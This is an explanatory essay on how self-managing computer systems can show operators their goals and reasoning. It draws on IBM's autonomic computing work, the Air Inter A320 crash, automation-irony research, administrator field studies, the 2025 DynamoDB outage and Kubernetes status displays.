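# How self-managing systems can show users what they are trying to do

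## What is a self-managing system, and why do its users need to understand it?

A self-managing system is a computer system that configures, tunes, repairs or protects itself to meet goals that people set. Examples include a web service that rents extra servers when traffic rises and a database that adjusts its own memory settings. People specify the result they want, and the software chooses the steps, usually without human approval. Those who rely on the system, or who are responsible for it when it fails, then have to infer from the outside what goal it is pursuing and why it acted as it did. This is hard when the system's choice depends on facts that nobody is looking at, because a sensible action can then look like a fault.

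Much of the vocabulary for such systems comes from IBM, which in 2001 launched a programme to build them under the name autonomic computing.

### The problem IBM named

Paul Horn, the head of IBM's research division, made the case for self-managing systems on 8 March 2001 in a talk to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard. IBM published his argument that October as a manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*. Horn argued that complexity had become the industry's main obstacle, and that the race for smaller, faster and cheaper machines was a distraction from it. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers. Companies had connected machines from many vendors and then opened them to the internet, and people had to install, tune and repair these systems. Horn cited estimates that a billion people online would need more than 200 million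 IT workers to support them. Even with enough staff, he thought, people could not make the necessary decisions fast enough.

Cost was another argument for self-managing systems. Ganek and Corbi (2003), in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, attributed about 40% of outages to operator error. They blamed the difficulty of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds, and said explicitly that the operators' training was not the cause. A Berkeley study of March 2002, reported in Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing*, put labour costs at three to 18 times equipment costs, depending on the type of system. Ganek and Corbi took several of their other figures from vendors and analyst firms, and IBM was selling a remedy, so the direction of these numbers is more reliable than their exact size.

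Horn named the remedy after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, temperature and digestion without conscious effort. He thought computing systems should look after themselves in the same way, leaving people free to think about what they want done. He admitted that this was paradoxical, because the industry would have to build more complex systems to make things simpler for administrators and users. Under this plan, the complexity remains, but in parts of the system that people no longer watch.

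The manifesto listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system, which IBM's researchers soon reduced to four abilities. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described these abilities roughly as follows.

- Self-configuration: a new component registers itself and its capabilities, and the rest of the system adapts to its presence, following policies that specify what people want and leave open how to achieve it.
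- Self-optimisation: the system keeps experimenting with its own settings. Large databases and similar software have hundreds of these, and few people know how to tune them.
- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in software and hardware, a job that could take a team of programmers weeks.
- Self-protection: the system defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread from one part to the next, and uses early warnings to head them off.

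Their example is an upgrade to an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of which modules depend on which to infer which of the three is at fault. It sends a problem ticket to a software developer, who is the first person in the example to hear that anything happened.

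IBM never sold a complete system of this kind. Nine years later, according to the slides of *System Administrators in the Wild!*, the company offered no "autonomic systems", although many aspects of its hardware and software had improved. Self-managing features were added piecemeal to other products, and the ideas about how to organise them lasted better than the brand.

### The control loop

Kephart and Chess described self-managing systems as built from one kind of unit, which consists of a managed element and an autonomic manager. The managed element can be a printer, a processor, a database or a whole application. The autonomic manager is the software that controls it. (In this literature, "manager" always means a program, not a person.) Ganek and Corbi added sensors, through which the manager takes readings from the element, and effectors, through which it makes changes. The manager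 runs a loop that connects the readings to the changes.

1. Monitor. The manager collects measurements from the managed element and its surroundings, such as response times, error logs and the load on each machine.
2. Analyse. It compares the measurements with what people have asked for. If a service agreement promises a certain response time, this step establishes whether the time is within bounds and, if it isn't, what may be wrong.
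3. Plan. It works out a sequence of actions likely to improve matters. For this it needs a model, meaning some way of predicting what each possible action would lead to.
4. Execute. It carries out the plan through the effectors. The next round of measurements shows the effect, and the loop starts again.

All four steps draw on a shared store that Kephart and Chess labelled "knowledge". One can think of it as holding the policies people have set, the model, and a record of how the system has behaved.

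This store can change while the system runs. Kephart (2005) pointed out in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* that a manager may use the measurements it collects to revise its model of how its settings affect performance, or its forecast of future demand. The same readings can therefore lead to one action in March and a different one in June, even if nobody has changed the system in between. An operator's understanding of how the system behaves may become outdated as a result.

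Real systems also run many loops at once. Kephart described a database that must answer a given number of queries a minute and make a full backup every 24 hours. One part of its manager calculates that queries need 25% more bandwidth and 10% more memory. Another calculates that the backup must start now, at high priority, to finish on time. These plans may conflict, but the software can't easily detect this because the two parts express their plans in different terms. A person watching the queries slow down has less information than the software does.

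### Three ways to say what you want

People steer a self-managing system through policies, and Kephart separated three kinds.

An action policy specifies that the system should take action A when condition C holds. Most of the older research on policy dealt with this kind. A goal policy describes a result and leaves the actions to the system. It divides the system's possible states into desirable and undesirable ones, and the manager has to find a way from the current state to a desirable one. A utility function gives each state s a number, U(s). The manager then looks for the reachable state with the largest U(s), which lets it trade speed against cost, for instance, when it can't have both.

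Each step along this range gives the system more freedom and makes it harder to predict. Anyone who can read an action policy can predict what the system will do. With a goal policy, a reader knows what outcome the system is aiming for but has to guess how it will get there. With a utility function, even the outcome depends on how the system resolves trade-offs. Kephart favoured utility functions as a common language for objectives, but conceded that people find them difficult and awkward to specify.

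Ordinary goals cause problems too. IBM's field researchers found that even a policy as simple as updating the operating system's patches every four months needs exceptions in real installations, because a patch may be incompatible with another program or the system may be too busy that week to take down. Kephart concluded that people would have to revise policies repeatedly. Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to greatly reduce the number of human errors, but also to greatly magnify the consequences of any error people still made in specifying goals. A mistaken goal affects everything the manager controls, rather than the one machine a mistyped command would damage. It does so through a series of individually reasonable actions, which makes the damage very difficult to trace back to the goal. They worried about sabotage for the same reason, since an attacker who can alter a high-level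 policy gains far more leverage than one who breaks into a single server.

### A constructed example: the web shop

An invented example shows the difficulty. A web shop has an autonomic manager with one policy, which is to keep page time under 200 milliseconds at the lowest cost. "Page time" here means the time within which 95% of pages load. A sale has just ended, so the shop is running fourteen servers, more than its traffic now needs. Each server can handle 100 requests a second and holds 50 connections open to a shared database, which slows down when it has more than 500 connections.

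Traffic now rises from 700 to 900 requests a second, and page time goes from 180 to 350 ms. The manager responds by removing four of the 14 servers.

To an operator with a graph of traffic and a graph of page time, this looks deranged. The shop is busier, the pages are slow, and the software is switching machines off. Her obvious move is to put the servers back and add a few more. The arithmetic is against her:

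| Servers | Requests a second they can handle | Database connections | At 900 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 400 | too few servers |
| 9 | 900 | 450 | enough, with nothing to spare |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | enough, and the database is within its limit |
| 14 | 1,400 | 700 | database slow |
| 16 | 1,600 | 800 | database slower still |

The database was the bottleneck all along. Each server holds 50 connections to it, so fourteen servers hold 700, which is 200 too many. At 700 requests a second the database was slower than it should have been but kept up, and at 900 it doesn't. Every server the operator adds brings another 50 connections and makes the pages slower. Ten servers hold only 500 connections and can still carry the traffic.

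This example also shows how the kinds of policy differ. Under an action policy such as "when page time passes 200 ms, add two servers", the system would have made the operator's mistake automatically each time the pages got slower. The shop's real policy is a goal with a small piece of utility function attached, because "at the least cost" ranks the states that meet the goal. For a full utility function, the owner would have to decide how many slow pages are worth one server, so that the manager could choose sensibly on a day when it can't meet the target. People find that kind of number awkward to supply.

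The same decision can also be wrong. Suppose an engineer upgraded the database last month to handle 1,000 connections, but nobody updated the manager's model, and something else is slowing the pages. The manager still removes four servers, for the same recorded reason. At the moment the manager acts, the operator's two graphs look the same as they did when the decision was right. Trusting the software more or less won't help her tell the two cases apart. She needs to see that the manager relied on a limit of 500 connections.

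### Operators, end users and situation awareness

The woman at the graphs is an operator, a person responsible for supervising the system, such as an administrator, an on-call engineer or, in aviation, a pilot. The shop's customers are end users, who rely on the system to do something else and don't run it. A customer needs the page to load and perhaps, if it doesn't, to find out whether the order went through. Information about database connections wouldn't help with either. Operators and end users therefore need to understand different things about the system, and operators have the greater need.

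Operators of a self-managing system practice supervisory control, which means they set goals, watch, and intervene while a machine carries out the actions. In *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, Barrett, Maglio and colleagues (2004) used the term to describe how autonomic computing would change administrators' work. Instead of setting each component by hand, administrators would write policies covering many components at once, and their controls would become both more powerful and more dangerous.

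Supervising well takes situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Barrett and colleagues reduced it to three questions that an operator should be able to answer: What is it doing? Why is it doing that? What will it do next? They took these from a 1989 report by E. L. Wiener on computerised airliner cockpits. The operator of the web shop can answer the first question because she can watch the servers go, but she can't answer the second, so she can only guess at the third.

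Barrett's team observed administrators at work in large service centres in the United States. On visits of three to five days, two researchers at a time followed database and web administrators, usually one a day, and collected nearly 200 hours of video. They found that administrators normally work with an incomplete picture of the system. One said that if operating a system required understanding all of it, "we are lost". In one case, a misconfigured firewall was blocking traffic between two servers. Each system involved had its own management screen, and none showed how they all fitted together, so the administrators spent hours switching between tools and calling in experts. The researchers thought a simple drawing of the configuration would have made the fault obvious.

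These were mostly conventional systems that people configured by hand, so the study can't show how self-management affects understanding. It does show that operators' understanding was already incomplete. Barrett and colleagues expected automation to reduce it further unless designers took care, because designers tend to hide details that they believe operators no longer need. Operators need those details again when there is an automation surprise, an action by the system that they did not expect. Horn's earlier manifesto sketches a future computing utility whose systems handle over 95% of their own administration and leave people the "truly exceptional challenges", so operators would deal with the systems' inner workings only when something had gone badly wrong.

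### Two meanings of "transparent"

The early literature is confusing on this subject partly because one word did two opposite jobs.

In a summary of the new programme dated 15 October 2001, IBM Research (2001) listed "transparent" among the qualities a user should notice, meaning that the system would do its tasks and adapt to the user's needs "without dragging the user into the intricacies of its workings". This is an established usage in computing, where a transparent mechanism is one that people look straight through. Horn's manifesto has the same ideal. Its eighth characteristic, "perhaps most critical for the user", is that the system keeps its complexity hidden, and Horn closed by proposing that success would mean customers thinking about their computers about as often as about their heartbeat. Marin Litoiu, a researcher at IBM Canada, told IT World Canada that he wanted computers to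 "hide behind the wall, like electricity".

Human-factors writers, who study how people work with machines, use "transparent" in roughly the opposite sense to IBM. They mean that people can see into the system, whereas a system that is transparent in IBM's sense hides its workings completely. Computing has always progressed by wrapping details in black boxes so that people could work at a higher level, but according to the slides of *System Administrators in the Wild!*, this succeeds only when the box is either completely reliable or "at least partly transparent".

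The two ideals are easier to reconcile than the two usages. The shop's customers are better off not hearing about database connections, and so is the operator when things are quiet. But the condition on the slides is strict, and a system whose model can go out of date doesn't meet the first half of it. The nervous system is also a poorer guide than it first appears, because operators set goals for the systems they run and answer to an employer for them, which people don't do for their own reflexes or digestion. Even Horn's favourite case includes an exception. When danger threatens, he wrote, the body prepares itself while the conscious mind is aware only of the key information it needs to decide whether to fight or run. The designer of a self-managing system has to work out what that key information is, and the manifesto contains no guidance on this.

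From here on, we use "transparency" only in the second sense, meaning how far a system lets people see its goals, its reasons and the results it expects.

### The demand that followed

Researchers on the programme itself soon took up the problem. In *Dealing with Ghosts*, published in an issue of the *IBM Systems Journal* devoted to autonomic computing, Russell, Maglio and colleagues (2003) began by observing that nobody imagines excluding people entirely. End users will still do their jobs with these systems, and administrators will still maintain, monitor and debug them. They asked how people can tell what an autonomic system is trying to do, how such a system should present itself to them, and how designers can shape the experience so that it amplifies what users can do.

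Their main claim was that autonomic computing makes designing the user's experience harder and more critical than before. Users must be able to understand, review and change the actions a system takes by itself. A person who orders an action at least knows the reason for it. When the system starts the action, the reason exists only inside the system until something reveals it, so, they argued, much depends on the system's ability to explain what it is doing and why.

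The claim is that users need more than explanation, and the web shop example shows why. If the database limit is 500, one line giving the manager's reason is enough to stop the operator from adding servers. If the limit is out of date, the same line shows her the error, but she also needs a way to correct the number and get her four servers back.

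## What goes wrong when people cannot tell what the system is doing?

Pilots had to make sense of automation well before most administrators did. Earl Wiener's three questions (what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?) come from his 1989 NASA report, *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft*. A glass cockpit has computer screens in place of most of the dials. Wiener spent three years studying crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, which was highly automated for its time. The pilots were mostly enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and their mistakes.

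Mode confusion is a common cause of automation surprises. A mode is a setting that changes what a control does or what a number means, as Caps Lock changes what a keyboard types. In mode confusion, the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. Her action is right for the mode she has in mind, so she has little reason to check it. If the result surprises her, she at least learns that something is wrong, so the confusion is more dangerous when she notices nothing surprising in time to respond.

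### The Air Inter crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter, flying from Lyon to Strasbourg, hit a mountain about 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The main source is the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), which presents 22 months of work by a commission of investigation.

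The A320's autopilot offered two ways to control a descent. The pilot set the rate of descent in feet per minute in vertical speed mode, or the slope in degrees in flight path angle mode. The two modes shared one knob and one small display window, and a push-button some distance from the knob switched between them. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", while a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". Letters in the window identified the mode, but the digits were three times as large.

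The same button also changed how the autopilot steered. It paired vertical speed with heading (the direction the nose points) and flight path angle with track (the aircraft's path over the ground). The controller was giving the crew headings to fly, so they had a reason to stay in heading mode. A pilot who stayed there was also in vertical speed mode, whether or not he was thinking about it.

The crew were busy. They had planned to approach from the opposite direction with a radio landing aid and then circle round, but the controller expected them to come straight in. When the captain learned that his plan meant waiting for three departures, he accepted an approach he had not prepared. While briefing it, he worked out that the descent slope was 3.3 degrees, which at approach speed means losing about 800 feet per minute. The controller guided them back by radar to the start of the approach,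 but the last turn left them to one side of the correct track. They had about a minute to correct their direction, lower the flaps and wheels, and begin the descent. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

The flight recorders allowed the commission to reconstruct what followed:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 58 | The autopilot leaves level flight and the descent begins |
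| 44 | The descent rate passes 1,000 feet per minute |
| about 40 | The vertical speed indicator turns amber and stays amber |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the intended slope |
| 28 | The captain notices the high airspeed and extends the airbrakes |
| 18 | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its position |
| 16 | The captain says they will have to watch that it doesn't descend, and the co-pilot talks about the approach track |
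| 1 | A synthetic voice announces "two hundred", the height in feet above the ground |

The aircraft had settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, four times the proper rate. The autopilot stayed engaged until at least the last second, and neither pilot tried to stop the descent.

The commission could not establish with certainty why the rate was so high. It concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and it judged a mistake by the captain "quite probable" and a fault in the control panel "very improbable". The captain may have forgotten to change mode, or accidentally pressed an identical button beside the knob. He may also have meant to use vertical speed all along and dialled in the number from his briefing without thinking, which would be a slip and not mode confusion. Mode confusion is therefore a likely explanation, but nobody has proved it. The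 FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the American aviation regulator's account of the crash, calls the selection error "highly probable", which is stronger than the French finding.

Under every hypothesis, the pilots also failed to notice the result. The commission described several features of the displays that bear on this second failure. Air Inter's pilots learned to check everything they selected on the panel against the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected vertical speed or angle. It showed the active mode and drew a box around the mode's name for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot had to look almost directly at the name to read it. The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, beyond which the pilot had to read two digits. The navigation screen showed the aircraft's position on a detailed map, viewed from above, but had no equivalent picture of its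 height above the terrain.

The flight director gave a reassuring indication. It shows whether the aircraft is following the autopilot's commands, with crossed bars that meet in the centre when it is. According to the commission, the bars were centred during the descent because the aircraft was doing exactly what its settings required. No instrument compared those settings with what the pilots intended. A dashboard that reports whether an autonomic manager has met its goal has the same limitation, because it will look healthy even when somebody entered the wrong goal.

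It would be easy to blame the crash on the two-digit display, and the commission did not do so. It wrote that it was "totally unable" to demonstrate a direct causal link between the layout and the accident. The two pilots communicated poorly and skipped the prescribed height checks, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. They also missed the nose-down attitude, which the A320 displayed in the conventional way. This suggests that they had simply stopped monitoring the vertical path, and the commission thought the captain probably had almost total confidence that the autopilot would do what he had asked, or what he thought he had asked. (How trust turns into over-reliance is a large subject of its own.)

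The commission found that other pilots had made many errors of the same type in A320 training. In two similar incidents, a ground proximity warning alerted the crew that the aircraft was not in the descent mode they thought. The commission therefore recommended showing the target value on the main display and making the panel's figures unambiguous. According to the FAA, the panel now shows a vertical speed of that size as "-3300".

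### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was among the researchers whose work the Ministry of Transport and Tourism commission found particularly useful. *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 paper, argues that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. It is mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks.

1. Designers automate partly because they regard operators as unreliable and inefficient. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes become a source of operating problems.
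2. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and operators get whatever is left. In practice, they must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. People are poor at this kind of watching. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.
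4. The operator often can't check the machine's decisions either. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, or takes more factors into account, no person can verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.
5. Taking over requires skill and knowledge that people keep through practice, and the automation has removed most of the practice.
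6. It also requires a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator whom an alarm summons to an emergency has no such interval.
7. Automatic control can hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a leak or a failing part keeps the readings normal until it can compensate no further, and the operator then receives the problem at its worst.

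The operator therefore has to do the hardest part of the job with the least preparation. Reliability makes this worse, because a system that rarely fails gives people little practice at dealing with failure. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The fourth premise applies especially to self-managing computer systems, because an autonomic manager that weighs hundreds of settings is there to do what no administrator can. The fifth, about how quickly skills fade, needs evidence from each occupation. The argument does not imply that automation makes a system less safe overall, since a plant may have far fewer emergencies even if its operators handle each one worse. Bainbridge did not conclude that designers should stop automating, and much of her paper concerns ways computers could support operators. Her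 argument leaves open how far better design can remove these difficulties and how far they are inherent in supervising a machine.

### Norman's reply

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought the fault was largely in the design. His 1990 paper, *The "Problem" with Automation: Inappropriate Feedback and Interaction, Not "Over-Automation"*, answered a common complaint that modern aircraft had too much automation.

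One of his cases illustrates Bainbridge's seventh premise. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in an outer engine over the Pacific. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to one side, and the autopilot corrected for this until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

Norman then imagined the same flight with a human co-pilot at the controls. As the aircraft pulled harder to one side, the co-pilot would probably mention that he was having to correct more and more. The captain would have handed over just as much of the work, but would hear about the trouble while it was still small. Norman concluded that the problem was the autopilot's lack of feedback. He placed such automation at an intermediate level of intelligence, able to take over the work but not to handle every abnormality or communicate sensibly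 about what it was doing. A simpler device would have left the crew in control, and a much more capable one might have handled the trouble alone or alerted them to it. Since automation was going to remain between the two, he wanted it to give continual, informative feedback even when everything seemed normal.

Norman's account of the China Airlines case is persuasive, but it fits the Strasbourg crash less neatly. The A320 gave its pilots several signs of a steep descent, including an amber warning. Norman could reasonably reply that coloured digits are much easier to miss than a colleague asking whether you really meant 3,300 feet per minute. But the co-pilot said nothing about the rate of descent, because he and the captain were both watching the approach track. Good feedback has to reach people whose attention is elsewhere.

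Bainbridge and Norman both warn about automation that compensates for problems silently, but they differ over how much better feedback would help. On Norman's view, giving the same automation much better feedback should remove most of the trouble people have when they take over from it. If Bainbridge is right that skills fade without practice, some trouble will remain, because a person who is shown exactly what is happening can still be slow to understand it or clumsy in responding.

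### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). "Out of the loop" describes an operator who has stopped taking part in the control of a system and has trouble resuming it. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, which is a program that recommends choices from stored rules. The experiment compared five degrees of automation, meaning how much of the deciding and acting the machine did:

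- people decided without help;
- the system made recommendations and the person chose;
- the system chose, but needed the person's consent to act;
- the system acted unless the person vetoed its choice;
- the system did everything.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide. Intermediate levels of automation, in which people still took part in deciding, did less harm.

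Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness by asking participants about the task. Automation had not noticeably weakened participants' grasp of the basic facts, but it had weakened their understanding of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information, since participants were watching a machine make choices instead of working through the choices themselves.

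This result gives Bainbridge some support. It also limits what Norman's remedy can achieve, because these participants had taken in the facts and still lacked understanding. The experiment was short and the task was simple, so we can't infer from it how much slower an experienced engineer would be in a real failure. It also measured the disadvantage of automation only when the automation broke, and an organisation has to weigh that against the benefits on all the days when it worked.

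### Administrators at work

Barrett and colleagues at IBM's Almaden laboratory applied this literature to computer operations. They warned that automation has a history of making operators less vigilant and more passive. The workload falls when things go well and rises in a crisis, when operators must quickly understand a complex system in an unexpected state. The researchers grouped their observations from visits to service centres under three activities that they thought autonomic computing could make harder: rehearsing changes, maintaining situation awareness, and handling several tasks at once.

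Administrators rehearsed changes because they could take production systems down only during short maintenance windows. They might spend a week preparing a handful of commands. One database site had three levels of practice system, from an empty "sandbox" to an exact replica of the production server, and administrators usually tried a change on each before making it in production.

A database administrator whom the researchers called Christine was preparing to move some tables to a new file system, which she had never done before. Her colleague Mike sat beside her with the notes and scripts from the last time he had done it. At each stage they edited the scripts by hand to change the server names, and they lost a semicolon in one of these edits. In the final rehearsal the script produced errors, and they stopped it after several of its commands had run.

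They believed that the script had created a faulty table and tried to delete it, but the table did not exist. The database returned error messages that seemed to mean they had mistyped the delete command. They looked up the documentation and tried many other commands before they realised that there was nothing to delete. It took over an hour to return the system to its starting point. The missing semicolon was a trivial mistake, and most of the delay came from their wrong belief about the state of the system. Each error message fitted that belief well enough that they did not question it, much as the centred bars fitted the Air Inter crew's belief that their descent was normal.

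Nobody in that episode was supervising an autonomic manager. Barrett and colleagues expected self-management to add the risk that a person and a computer might interpret a high-level policy differently. A rehearsal would then have to test the goal as well as the commands. They recommended making it easy to build test systems and keep them consistent with production systems. Administrators should also be able to undo changes quickly and write their own tests of the whole system, since no component designer can foresee every use. Administrators could have new automation make recommendations at first, then let it act on its own once they were comfortable with its advice.

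They wanted operators to maintain situation awareness without watching an autonomic system constantly, which would defeat the purpose of having one. They proposed that the display give the operator a mental model complete enough for everyday work, and let her quickly get as much detail as she needs when something goes wrong. Without that detail, administrators lost hours to the misconfigured firewall. The same work also retells a case from David Oppenheimer in which an operator reformatted a backup disk, assuming that a second backup existed. The second backup had failed long before, and the main database crashed during the reformatting.

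The third activity gets less attention in the cockpit literature. Administrators run many long jobs at once, and they get sidetracked. In three troubleshooting episodes, they spent about 25% of the time on problems other than the original one, such as finding the person who could grant access to a server. One administrator started the wrong type of backup because she was discussing a related subject as she typed. Another, in the middle of a critical task, asked a colleague to run a simple procedure from his own office because she was afraid of typing a command into the wrong window. One group joked about a standing award for whoever had most recently typed a command into the wrong window.

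Barrett's team expected autonomic systems to make this worse, because one person would supervise networks, storage and databases together, as well as the layers of managers controlling them. They recommended interfaces that show several parts and levels of the system at once, with clear cues about which system each window controls. Some existing tools instead made it hard to switch between tasks. IBM's own console for its WebSphere web server software had step-by-step "wizards" that lost all completed steps if the administrator switched to another task.

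### The later guidelines

By 2007 the group had made 16 visits to six sites over four years. In *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies*, Haber and Bailey turned these observations into more specific advice. They mainly complained that designers build tools for one person doing one task, whereas administrators work with many tools and colleagues. In one two-and-a-half-hour troubleshooting session, the administrator spent 90% of the time communicating with other administrators and 6% gathering information and running commands on the affected system.

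In several of the reported cases, administrators had information that did not help them. One was configuring a server so that two others could communicate when he received the message "Cannot reach server: Error 1231A". The message did not identify the server, so he guessed, and spent several hours investigating the wrong machine. A server name and port number would have let him isolate the cause very quickly. Another administrator lost 45 minutes because two tools from the same vendor described the same configuration so differently that he thought they were reporting different things.

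Haber and Bailey also surveyed 101 administrators about command lines, where the user types instructions, and graphical interfaces. Of the respondents, 81% found command lines more trustworthy, against 4% for graphical tools, and 75% found them more accurate, against 11%. Graphical tools were easier to use for 47%, and command lines for 39%. The respondents came through professional associations, so they may not represent all administrators. The field observations suggest that administrators prefer command lines partly because a command usually returns current information or nothing, while a graphical window stays on the screen after its data has stopped updating.

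Their guidelines on understanding the system include these:

- Put a time on displayed information, so that people can see how old it is.
- Record every setting that changes, along with who started the operation and, optionally, why.
- After a script fails, show what it has already changed.
- Show both the settings a system loaded when it started and the ones it is using now, because they may differ.
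- Let people compare a configuration with an earlier one, or with that of a working system.

The third guideline would have spared Christine and Mike most of their search for a table that did not exist. The second matters more when a machine is making the changes, although a log that attributes a change to an autonomic manager still needs to include why the manager made it. Haber and Bailey admitted that they had not tested the effects or costs of the guidelines. They also recognized that developers neglect even simple guidelines because teams often have to finalize the wording of messages before the rest of the interface is finished, and because they prefer generic messages that they can reuse.

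### The DynamoDB failure of October 2025

A failure at Amazon left a large self-managing system in a state from which only people could recover it. Many services at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory for turning names into network addresses. DynamoDB keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and software updates them as equipment is added or breaks.

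AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. A Planner monitors the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, and regularly produces a new plan for where requests should go. Three Enactors apply these plans to DNS, working independently in separate locations so that one failure can't stop them all. The disruption came from an unlucky sequence of events between two of the Enactors, A and B. The plan numbers here are invented to make the order easier to follow.

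1. Enactor A picks up plan 10, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner continues to produce plans. Enactor B picks up plan 20 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 20 with plan 10. Its check was correct when it made it, but is now out of date.
4. Enactor B finishes and runs its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This includes plan 10, which is now in use. All the network addresses for DynamoDB's main entry in that region disappear.
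5. With the active plan gone, the records are in an inconsistent state that prevents every Enactor from applying any later plan.

The automation could handle many kinds of failure, but it could not recover from this one without manual intervention. The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source by 12:38 am, 50 minutes later, and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 am.

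AWS describes the faults and the repairs but not the engineers' screens or alarms, so those 50 minutes are not evidence that a bad interface slowed the search. The case does illustrate Bainbridge's second premise, because people had to deal with a failure that the automation's designers had not provided for.

The software that manages the physical servers behind AWS's rented machines had lost its leases on many of those servers. After the DNS repair, it tried to renew all the leases at once, and the renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, which created still more work. Engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this, and they tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 am. The leases were back by 5:28 am.

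New machines then started before their network settings had fully arrived. Automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment, and the software repeatedly took it out of service and put it back. The extra load slowed the health checks and triggered automatic failovers that removed more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic failovers, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. AWS also disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protections against applying a wrong plan.

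## How should a system show its goals, plans and actions?

Much of today's infrastructure software shows what it is trying to do by displaying the state people have asked for next to the state the system is in. The best-known example is Kubernetes, open-source software that Google released in 2014 for running programs across a group of machines. Its displays do much well, but they leave out much of what researchers think an operator needs.

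### What Kubernetes shows

An administrator using Kubernetes writes a file declaring the state she wants, such as fourteen running copies of the shop's web server, instead of ordering it to start a program. (Each copy counts as one server in the web shop example.) Kubernetes stores this declaration as the "spec", alongside a "status" that records what its software has observed. A controller, the Kubernetes counterpart of an autonomic manager, repeatedly compares the two and acts to close any gap. If a machine running two copies fails, the administrator sees "14/14" change to "12/14", and the controller starts two more.

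The status also contains conditions, which are short entries on things like whether an update is still progressing. Each condition gives a brief reason and the time it last changed. Separate records called events describe individual actions and failures. For instance, when Kubernetes can't find room for a program, the event lists how many machines lacked memory or processor time. Kubernetes also numbers the versions of a spec, and many controllers record which version they last dealt with, so an operator can tell whether a status refers to her latest instructions.

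She can therefore see what the software is working towards before it gets there, which she couldn't learn from a log of commands. But fourteen is somebody's guess at how many servers will keep pages fast, and the declaration doesn't mention page time. When the shop's manager decides on ten servers, it changes the declared number to ten. The display shows a gap for a minute or so, then "10/10" with no sign of a problem, whether the decision was right or wrong. The centred bars in the Air Inter cockpit also looked the same whether the chosen target was right or wrong.

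Kubernetes has an optional component, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, that does work from a measurement. It calculates

new number = current number × current reading ÷ target reading

and rounds up. Suppose the shop's owner gave it page time as the reading and 200 ms as the target. With fourteen servers and a page time of 350 ms, it would work out 14 × 350 ÷ 200 = 24.5 and ask for 25 servers, unless somebody had set a lower maximum. Those servers would hold 1,250 connections to a database that slows down above 500. The event would report the new size and give the reason that page time was above target. That is true, and it is also what the operator would have thought of herself. The event omits the assumption inside the formula, which is that pages get faster in proportion as the number of servers grows. It also omits any forecast of page time with 25 servers. With a forecast on the screen,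 she would have a chance of noticing, a few minutes later, that the assumption had failed.

Kubernetes deletes events after an hour by default. An operator woken by an alarm at 3 a.m. may find that the record of a decision made at 1:30 is already gone.

### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what a fuller display should contain. The work came from the US Army Research Laboratory, which wanted soldiers to be able to supervise robots and planning software. "Agent" is their word for a machine or program that pursues goals with some independence, so a self-managing system counts as one. They based their model on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, and it has one level of information for each of the three parts of that awareness:

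1. The system's current state, its goal, its progress and the action it proposes.
2. Its reasons for the action, including the constraints it took into account, such as limited fuel or ground that a vehicle can't cross.
3. The result it expects, how likely success is, and how uncertain these predictions are.

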